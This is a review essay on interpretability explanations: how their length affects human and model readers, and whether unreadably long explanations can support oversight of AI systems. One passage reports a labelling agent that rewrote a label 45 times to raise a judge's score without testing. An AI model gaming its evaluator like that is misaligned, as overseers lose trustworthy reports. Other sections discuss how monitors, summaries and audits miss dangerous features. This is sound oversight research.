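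The researchers, though, found the mistake by noticing how much value the multipliers gave a bathroom. An explanation can help someone searching for a model's weaknesses in advance but hinder someone handling one case after another.

### Covering more of the system

A longer explanation can describe one part of a system more exactly or describe more parts. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished these two uses of length. They called an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system.

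Researchers built a music recommender that chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to the recommended songs, read paper explanations, and said after each song why they thought the system had picked it. The researchers counted correct and incorrect statements and turned them into a score from 0 to 10.

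In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, the group whose explanations were both sound and complete got three of the four highest scores. The researchers had expected this group to be overloaded and a medium explanation to work best, but most people with the medium one scored near the bottom. People with sound but incomplete explanations, who had a detailed sheet about the decision trees and little about the rest of the system, were also among the worst. People with such detailed sheets kept going back to them, looked less often at the overview of the whole system, and expressed about twice as much uncertainty as the others.

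People who understood more didn't always trust their explanations more. Those with complete but oversimplified explanations had the second-highest average understanding score, but they included the three people who trusted their explanations least. People with sound but incomplete explanations trusted them more than this group did, despite understanding less.

With four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. They do suggest that extra length is more useful when it tells readers about something they would otherwise miss. If so, for a neuron that responds to two unrelated things, naming the second would help more than refining the description of the first.

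### People who read labels

Four recent studies asked people to apply explanations of neurons or SAE features.

The best result comes from medicine. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features of a system that retrieves medical texts, and judged whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Their average judgment was right for 27 of 30 passages, and its correlation with the real activations was 0.81. In all three mistakes, the feature fired when the experts thought it wouldn't, so the labels may have been slightly too narrow. A single reader with a typical label would probably do worse, because the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores and an average of five experts is usually more accurate than one.

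In *C²R* (2026), three annotators did the job of the language models that usually write and test labels. They studied texts that activated each of 30 features, then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. Agreement is easy when most of the texts are unrelated to the feature. If ten of the 15 were unrelated and the predictions matched on all of them, agreement on the other five would be about 92%. The annotators had also seen the activating texts, so they weren't relying on a label alone. The language model's prompt limited its labels to 30 words.

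People did less well on images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), people worked out what two SAE features respond to, then predicted the activations on new images. The average correlation was 0.51 for a feature that responds to branches and 0.63 for one that responds to water. Google's Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88 on the same features, although it read captions of the images instead of seeing them.

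Detail seems to have helped some of these people. Six of the new images didn't activate the feature. Gemma recognised four of them as inactive, and 7 of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all. These seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others, but they may just have been more careful, and each person was reading their own description.

In the largest of the four studies, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to read a label and pick out the images that fit it. The workers made mistakes on about 13% of images, even with simple concepts such as "lizard". Such errors are a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a worker with this error rate would find about 9 of them and also pick about 129 images without one. A perfect label for a lizard neuron would then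 get a correlation of only about 0.21.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this problem by showing workers the most informative images and combining two workers' answers with an estimate of how often people make mistakes. They tested labels from five methods on 100 neurons in each of two image networks. The table compares the workers' correlations with those from SigLIP, the image model usually used for this task.

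| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted list cut to one concept | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

People and SigLIP ranked the methods in the same order on ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50, the only difference was that people ranked Describe-and-Dissect second, while SigLIP ranked it fourth. Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to write free-form descriptions, whereas the three methods SigLIP ranked above it choose a concept from a list. So there is no sign here that people prefer the simplest labels, although Oikarinen and colleagues warn that untrained workers might when a label needs specialist knowledge.

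The human workers' scores were lower than SigLIP's in nine of ten cases. Worker mistakes probably explain most of the difference, though SigLIP's scores also mostly cover every neuron in the layer instead of a sample. The largest drop, from 0.30 to 0.15, was for the method that uses SigLIP both to write its labels and to read them.

All five methods in this test produce what Oikarinen and colleagues call simple explanations. The test left out formulas and longer weighted lists, which cost more to test because workers have to check each concept separately. None of the four studies varied label length and measured its effect on readers.

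### What carries over to components

The alien rules, like Mu and Andreas's formulas, join conditions with AND and OR, so the response times are a reasonable first guess at how long people take to apply the formulas. At 1.6 to 2.4 seconds a term, the seven extra concepts in the long formula for unit 106 would take 11 to 16 seconds to apply to one photograph, about twice the earlier guess of a second per concept. An unfamiliar word in a label probably has the same effect as a new concept, and a worse one if the definition isn't on the page.

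The finding about unusual apartments may also apply to labels. Someone checking a text against each clause of a 60-word label could miss something strange about the text that the label doesn't mention. None of the studies covered here tested this with labels.

Other parts of these results don't transfer to labels for network components. The alien rules were correct by definition, and the multipliers were the ones the model really used. A label is only an approximation, so a reader can apply it correctly and still make a wrong prediction. Readers of a label also have to decide what a term such as "legal clause" means, which readers of the rules didn't. The people in these experiments had one small system to understand, while a network has thousands of components, most of which are irrelevant to any particular question.

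### People and language models as readers

The label that gets the best score from a language model may not be the best one for a person. A model processes every word of a 60-word label, even on the thousandth label, but people get tired and don't always read all of it.

Suppose a label, applied perfectly, makes the right yes-or-no prediction with probability a, and its reader applies it correctly with probability r. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the reader's prediction is right with probability

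a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r),

where the second term covers the cases in which a wrong label and a misreading cancel out. The table uses invented numbers.

| Label | Accuracy of the label (a) | Person in a hurry (r) | Person's accuracy | Language model (r) | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Long | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The long label is 9 points better for the model and 3 points worse for the person. If the person had plenty of time, r might stay at 0.95 for the long label, as the steady accuracy in the alien experiments suggests. The person's accuracy would then be 0.86, and the long label would be better for both.

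Nearly all the evidence on explanation length comes from model readers. In Zhang and Wang's test, a model's accuracy was still rising when labels reached 36 words, but it is unclear whether a person's would have stopped rising sooner. The studies in which models and people agree don't answer this question, because they used short labels, features that were easy to describe, or both.

Models also have knowledge that a particular person lacks, as with the label about bcrypt. A researcher who picks labels by a model's score will therefore get labels suited to readers with the model's knowledge. Medical experts could use labels about medical texts, but online workers probably couldn't.

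The experiment on label length proposed earlier could settle this if people read the same labels as the language model and the researcher timed them. The researcher should also ask some questions about what change to the text would switch the feature off, and include a few deliberately wrong labels to see whether readers notice. Oikarinen and colleagues paid 0.4 cents for each judgment of an image. At that rate, 200 features with labels of four lengths, 20 texts for each label and three readers for each text would take 48,000 judgments and cost $192. Reading a text takes longer than judging an image, so the real cost would be several times higher, but still small for a research project.

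## Whether an explanation too long to read can serve oversight

To oversee an AI system, someone has to check what it does, judge whether that is acceptable, and step in if it isn't. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for the overseer of a high-risk system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", watch for anomalies, and be able to intervene.

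Explanations of a network's components could help an overseer in three ways. They could help find a suspect feature, such as one that fires when a model is about to mislead its user. They could help audit one behaviour, such as how the model decides to refuse a request. Or they could help certify the whole model, which means vouching for how it will act on inputs that nobody has tried. The worry is that useful explanations will be too long for any of this:

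1. Oversight needs an accountable person who can judge what the explanation says.
2. A person can take in only so much.
3. An accurate explanation of a large model exceeds that amount.
4. So accurate explanations of large models can't serve oversight.

The conclusion that an explanation too long to read cannot serve oversight follows only if judging an explanation requires reading all of it and overseeing a model requires explaining all of it. Most of the objections reject one of these assumptions.

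### Who has to understand

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. By this definition, an overseer who can predict when a model will refuse a request understands its refusals, even if they have read only two pages of the thousand-page explanation behind the prediction.

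The accountable person could also rely on someone else's understanding. Kästner and Crook note that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe that someone, somewhere understands it deeply. A hospital director who signs off on a diagnostic system relies on experts in this way. But each expert's understanding is also limited, and one expert may not be enough for a large model.

A team can read a longer explanation than one expert can, but each member sees only part of it. Suppose a model has a million features with labels of ten words each. At 200 words a minute, one person would need about 830 hours to read the labels, while 20 people could finish in a working week. Each person would know 5% of the features. If a problem came from two features acting together, there would be a 95% chance that no single reader had seen both.

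Kästner and Crook argue that testing a system can't replace explaining it, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, and this one-sentence explanation made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

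### How much a person can take in

In the experiments on human readers, people mostly coped with longer explanations by taking more time, although some did worse with a full explanation than with none. So a careful reader is limited largely by the time available.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether people could understand an AI system even with unlimited time. A machine may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these with effort or a good translation, but others might be "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's computation but which no person could ever grasp. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in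 some suitable class, and the weak form that they can understand most of it. People may need concise explanations, memory devices and other tools to reach this understanding.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the principle. They argue that interpretability research depends on it, because if even the weak form is false, researchers can't explain networks to people. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because biologists have repeatedly learned to describe unfamiliar and complicated systems, inventing new concepts when they needed them.

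Even the strong form of the principle doesn't refute premise 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, which is true but doesn't limit how long the simulation takes. A person with pencil and paper can simulate a neural network too. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 28 million parameters outside its token tables. At one second per parameter, working through them for a single token would take almost 11 months without a break. Being able to understand the model eventually is little help to an overseer who has to decide within days.

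Kästner and Crook consider the related worry that developers release new systems faster than researchers can explain the old ones. They answer that findings about one language model may carry over to the next, since developers increasingly use similar designs. They also suggest a requirement that takes a long time to meet could be good, because it would give political institutions time to react before a system is in use everywhere.

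### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott defend premise 3 in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes. Researchers want a detailed description of such a model that is short enough to work with, and ideally short enough to hold in short-term memory, which Hendrycks and Hiscott put at less than a kilobyte, or around a paragraph. A description that short would be about a billion times smaller than the model. If one existed, they argue, engineers could probably make the model itself far simpler and more efficient, and we wouldn't have needed such a complex system in the first place.

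They also argue that a short explanation leaves out the cases that matter most. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule gets right. A short explanation keeps the main pattern but drops these exceptions, where risks often arise. If a model handles 10 million requests a day and an explanation correctly predicts what it does with 99.9% of them, the explanation is wrong about 10,000 requests a day, which could include all the dangerous ones.

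Their third argument is based on the field's record. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, and the parts they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving SAEs a lower priority, after SAEs had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

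The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph shows that no paragraph can stand in for the model, but an explanation doesn't have to. "The model looks up capital cities in a stored table" could be a correct explanation of how a model answers questions about capitals, even though it leaves out the table. Kästner and Crook add that patterns recur inside a network, so a researcher can describe a pattern once and then point to its copies, instead of going through GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one.

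The argument about exceptions is harder to answer. The sentence about capital cities doesn't identify which capitals the model gets wrong. An overseer can understand how the model works without that information, but needs it to vouch for every answer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons. In representation engineering, the method they favour, researchers find the pattern that goes with a concept such as honesty and then strengthen or suppress it. Hendrycks's group reports using it to make models more honest and to make them unlearn dual-use concepts. The method gives an overseer something very short, a reading labelled "honesty". But a one-word label for a pattern can be wrong in all the ways a one-word label for a neuron can, and it describes exceptions no better.

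### Making the model easier to explain

If explanations of ordinary models are too long, developers could train models that have shorter explanations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning nearly all of their weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

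To test whether sparsity made models easier to explain, researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. Disabling only the parts in the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model does depend on them.

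One circuit determines whether a model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons, and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head finds the detected mark and copies its type to the place where the string should close. This one behaviour can be explained in a paragraph, which Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt is possible for a whole model.

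Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Longer text dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also got the model to add an extra bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

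This is a good reply to the claim that short explanations miss the exceptions. A summary of the model's behaviour would have described it as closing brackets correctly and left out the failures on long lists. With an explanation of the mechanism, about as short, researchers could predict where the behaviour would fail before anyone had tested those cases. But Gao and colleagues picked the circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took roughly a day of a researcher's work. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look at.

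Making a model of a given total size sparser, with fewer nonzero weights, shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, so developers could in principle make up for the loss by building bigger models. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits small once a model had more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, in training and in use. They conclude that their method won't fully explain the most advanced models or produce interpretable ones of equal ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the size limit and the extra compute as obstacles.

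The high compute requirement also weakens one of Hendrycks and Hiscott's arguments. They expect a model with a short explanation to be replaceable by a more efficient one, but the models here that are easier to explain are much less efficient to run.

Researchers have since trained larger models with milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses networks of about 416 million parameters and sets between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero. Even at 90%, roughly 40 million weights remain nonzero. These networks learn only to choose the next step in a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean.

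Writing down an entire sparse model with 10 million nonzero weights out of 10 billion would take about 34 megabytes, since each nonzero weight needs about 11 bits to record its position and another 16 to record its value. That is 34,000 times the kilobyte that Hendrycks and Hiscott allow a reader, so sparsity helps much more with explaining one behaviour than with explaining the whole model.

### Whether one behaviour is enough

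Gao and colleagues suggest a way to use sparse models to study the dense ones that people deploy. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. To save compute, they propose training a sparse copy only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The result could go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

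Kästner and Crook doubt that explanations made for one context can deliver safety. An overseer wants to know what the system will do in situations nobody has thought of, and they argue that this requires knowing how its parts work together as a whole.

The behaviour of individual weights gives some support to this. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each. A refusal circuit found in short conversations might work differently in long ones. Gao and colleagues found that some parts of their circuits, but not all, keep the same meaning on ordinary code outside the task.

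An audit of one behaviour is limited by the auditor's choice of texts. This limit is much less serious than being unable to explain the behaviour at all, and auditors can add more texts and check again.

### Reading in layers

A long explanation is less of a burden if the overseer can start with an overview and read the details only where they need them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, whereas guarantees about a critical system need a precise one.

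Suppose the million feature labels form a tree of ten-line pages, where each line summarises another page or, at the bottom level, gives a feature's label. The tree is six levels deep, so a reader who knows what they are looking for reads 60 lines, or about 600 words, instead of 10 million.

The difficulty is that the summaries can leave out a dangerous feature. To reach it, the reader has to find a hint of it in the summary lines on five pages in a row. If each summary has a 90% chance of including the hint, the reader reaches the feature 59% of the time. If the chance is 50%, they reach it 3% of the time. Each line on the top page has to summarise 100,000 features, so a rare one is the first to be left out. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the same point about exceptions.

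Random checks only partly make up for this, because they are good for estimating the overall quality of the labels but very likely to miss a rare problem. If 1% of all labels are wrong, someone who carefully checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if a single feature in the million is dangerous, the chance that it is among those 300 is 0.03%.

An overseer who starts from something the model did has a much easier job. In the SAE for GPT-2 that Ayonrinde and colleagues used in their calculation, 65 of 25,000 features are active at a time. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote a particular word can read the labels of the 65 active features, about 650 words. The size of the dictionary hardly matters here, because the output determines which labels to read.

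### Claims that a machine checks

If a computer checks a proof, people don't have to read it, however long it is. They read the claim, for example that a network is right on at least 95% of its inputs, and trust a short program to check the proof. Premise 1 then applies only to the claim, not to the explanation behind it.

So far, proofs of this kind give useful guarantees only for very small networks, and ARC's estimates, which need less work, can be wrong. Even if these methods worked on large models, somebody would have to write down exactly what to prove. That is easy for a property like outputting the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an exact statement of what it means not to mislead a user. An overseer would have to judge whether the formal claim captures what they care about, and for a complicated property the claim itself might be too long to read.

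A machine can also test explanations without proving anything. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have a language model describe when a weight in a weight-sparse model matters by writing a short program that picks out positions in a text. To test the description, they remove the weight everywhere, then restore it only at the chosen positions and, in a separate run, only at the other positions. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's error by 0.010, and 0.002 of that increase remains when the weight is restored at the chosen positions, compared with 0.009 when it is restored at the others. The chosen positions then account for 80% of the weight's effect and the others for 10%. The description passes because the chosen positions must account for at least 75% and the others for at most 25%. The program can pick out at most half of all positions, so a description can't pass by covering everything.

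In the strictest version of the test, which repeats it on ten new samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one sparse model and about 10% in another. In the two dense models, 1.5% and 0.4% passed. No overseer would read tens of thousands of such descriptions, but they could still learn from the pass rates that 85% to 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable description. That figure may be more useful than the descriptions to somebody deciding whether to certify a model.

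### AI systems that read and summarise

An AI system could read the whole explanation and summarise it in a paragraph for the overseer. The overseer would then have to rely on the summary without being able to check it by reading the explanation.

The short labels that AI systems write for features are often faulty. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels that EleutherAI's standard tool had written for 50 SAE features, and 19 of them (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven were for features better described by their effect on the model's output. Two were false, and three were unclear or too wordy, including an 89-word label for something Parkhamchuk and Payne could say in 14 words.

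They then built an AI agent that could form hypotheses about a feature, test them on new sentences and revise its label. On 27 features, the agent's labels scored 81% on detection, compared with 85% for the standard tool. Labels by human experts, who had investigated the features more fully, scored only 58%. For a feature that fires on "so far", an expert's label added that it also fires on "thus far" and "to date". The expert's label scored 59%, while the standard tool's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

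Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the experts' labels were better and that their qualifications confused Claude Haiku 4.5, the model doing the scoring. The agent had learned which wordings scored well, and in one case it reworded a label 45 times for a gain of two points without running another test. If they are right, a pipeline of AI systems that writes labels for high scores will give overseers simple labels instead of the most accurate ones. But the sample is small, and some of the experts' labels may have been wrong, since one scored below chance.

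Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one model describes activations in a passage of English and a second rebuilds them from it, take this further. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested whether these passages are useful, true to their source and well written. They used a language model as three separate judges:

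- The usefulness judge sees only the passage. It answers questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, picks the real continuation from ten options, and predicts whether the model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
- The support judge sees the passage and the original text. It splits the passage into single claims and decides whether the text supports each one, contradicts it or does neither.
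- The writing judge sees only the passage. It counts unclear wording, statements that conflict with each other, and filler.

The table gives their results for four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models.

| Model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
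| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The passages are useful even though the source doesn't support most of their claims. In one example, the source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The passage correctly says that the text gives someone's real name, but the names it offers are Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A judge who reads it can still tell that the text is about a person's name, and would get many questions right.

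The writing judge flagged this passage only because the three names conflict. It can't see the original text, so it would have missed a single wrong name stated clearly. An overseer who reads only the summary has the same limitation. A second AI system that tidied up the passage for a busy reader might make things worse by removing the contradiction, which is the only visible sign of an error.

The passages contain more than the general topic. Lek and colleagues paired each text with a close variant that has a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the judge gave the right answer when it read the original text's passage with the probability it gave when it read the variant's. After a few hundred training steps, the right answer was typically 3 to 11 times as probable with the original's passage as with the variant's, up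 from about 2 to 3 times before. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap could come from the variant's passage misleading the judge.

In training runs on three models, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects rose as the reconstructions got better. Nothing in the training compares the passage with the original text. The reward depends only on how well the second model can rebuild the activations, and an invented name may help with that as much as a vague but true phrase.

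Lek and colleagues also found that the usual reward ignores some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a passage correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities, which is one bit of information. But the average of left and right is zero, so the second model's best single guess is no better than before, and the passage gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the second model a noisy copy of the activation along with the passage and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "right", and the passage is rewarded.

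With Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. Despite this improvement, most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. The passages were about as useful as before for answering questions about the text, and they had fewer writing defects.

These figures are hard to apply to oversight for two reasons. First, all three judges were the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so they may make the same mistakes. Second, "unsupported" means that the original text doesn't support a claim, but the claim could still be true of the activations. If a passage said that the model suspects it is being tested, the support judge would mark the claim as unsupported whether or not it was true, because the text wouldn't mention it. Overseers care most about claims of this kind, and this method can't check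 them.

When the support judge labels a claim as supported or contradicted by the text, it has to quote the words that show this. A human overseer can then check the verdict by reading one claim and one quotation instead of the whole source.

### Which uses each reply covers

The replies differ in which of the three uses they make possible.

| Reply | Finding a suspect feature | Auditing one behaviour | Certifying a whole model |
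|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one behaviour, perhaps with a sparse model | Only within that behaviour | Yes, for simple behaviours in small models | No |
| Read in layers | Yes, when starting from a known output | Partly | No |
| Let a machine check a proof or estimate | No | Only in very small networks | Only in principle |
| Let an AI system read and summarise | Yes, if a person checks each lead | Partly | No |

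Many false leads are acceptable in a search for suspect features, because they only waste time. Suppose an AI system reads a million labels and flags 100 features, 80 of which turn out to be harmless. A person who spends ten minutes on each flagged feature finds the 20 dangerous ones in about 17 hours, so the flags are useful even though most are wrong. But the person can't tell how many dangerous features the AI system failed to flag.

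Auditing one behaviour requires a correct explanation of it. The auditor can test the explanation by using it to predict what the model will do on an unusual input and then running the model on that input, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists. The auditor doesn't have to read a complete account of the model, and it doesn't matter much whether a person or a machine wrote the explanation. But explanations of complex behaviours may be too long to read. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce very large circuits in more capable models, and think people may need AI systems to make sense of them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

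The original argument is strongest for certification, because the overseer has to know that nothing important is missing. Short explanations, layered explanations and AI summaries all leave things out. With an AI summary, someone would also have to certify the AI system that wrote it. Only a proof avoids both problems, since the program that checks it can be short enough for a person to inspect.
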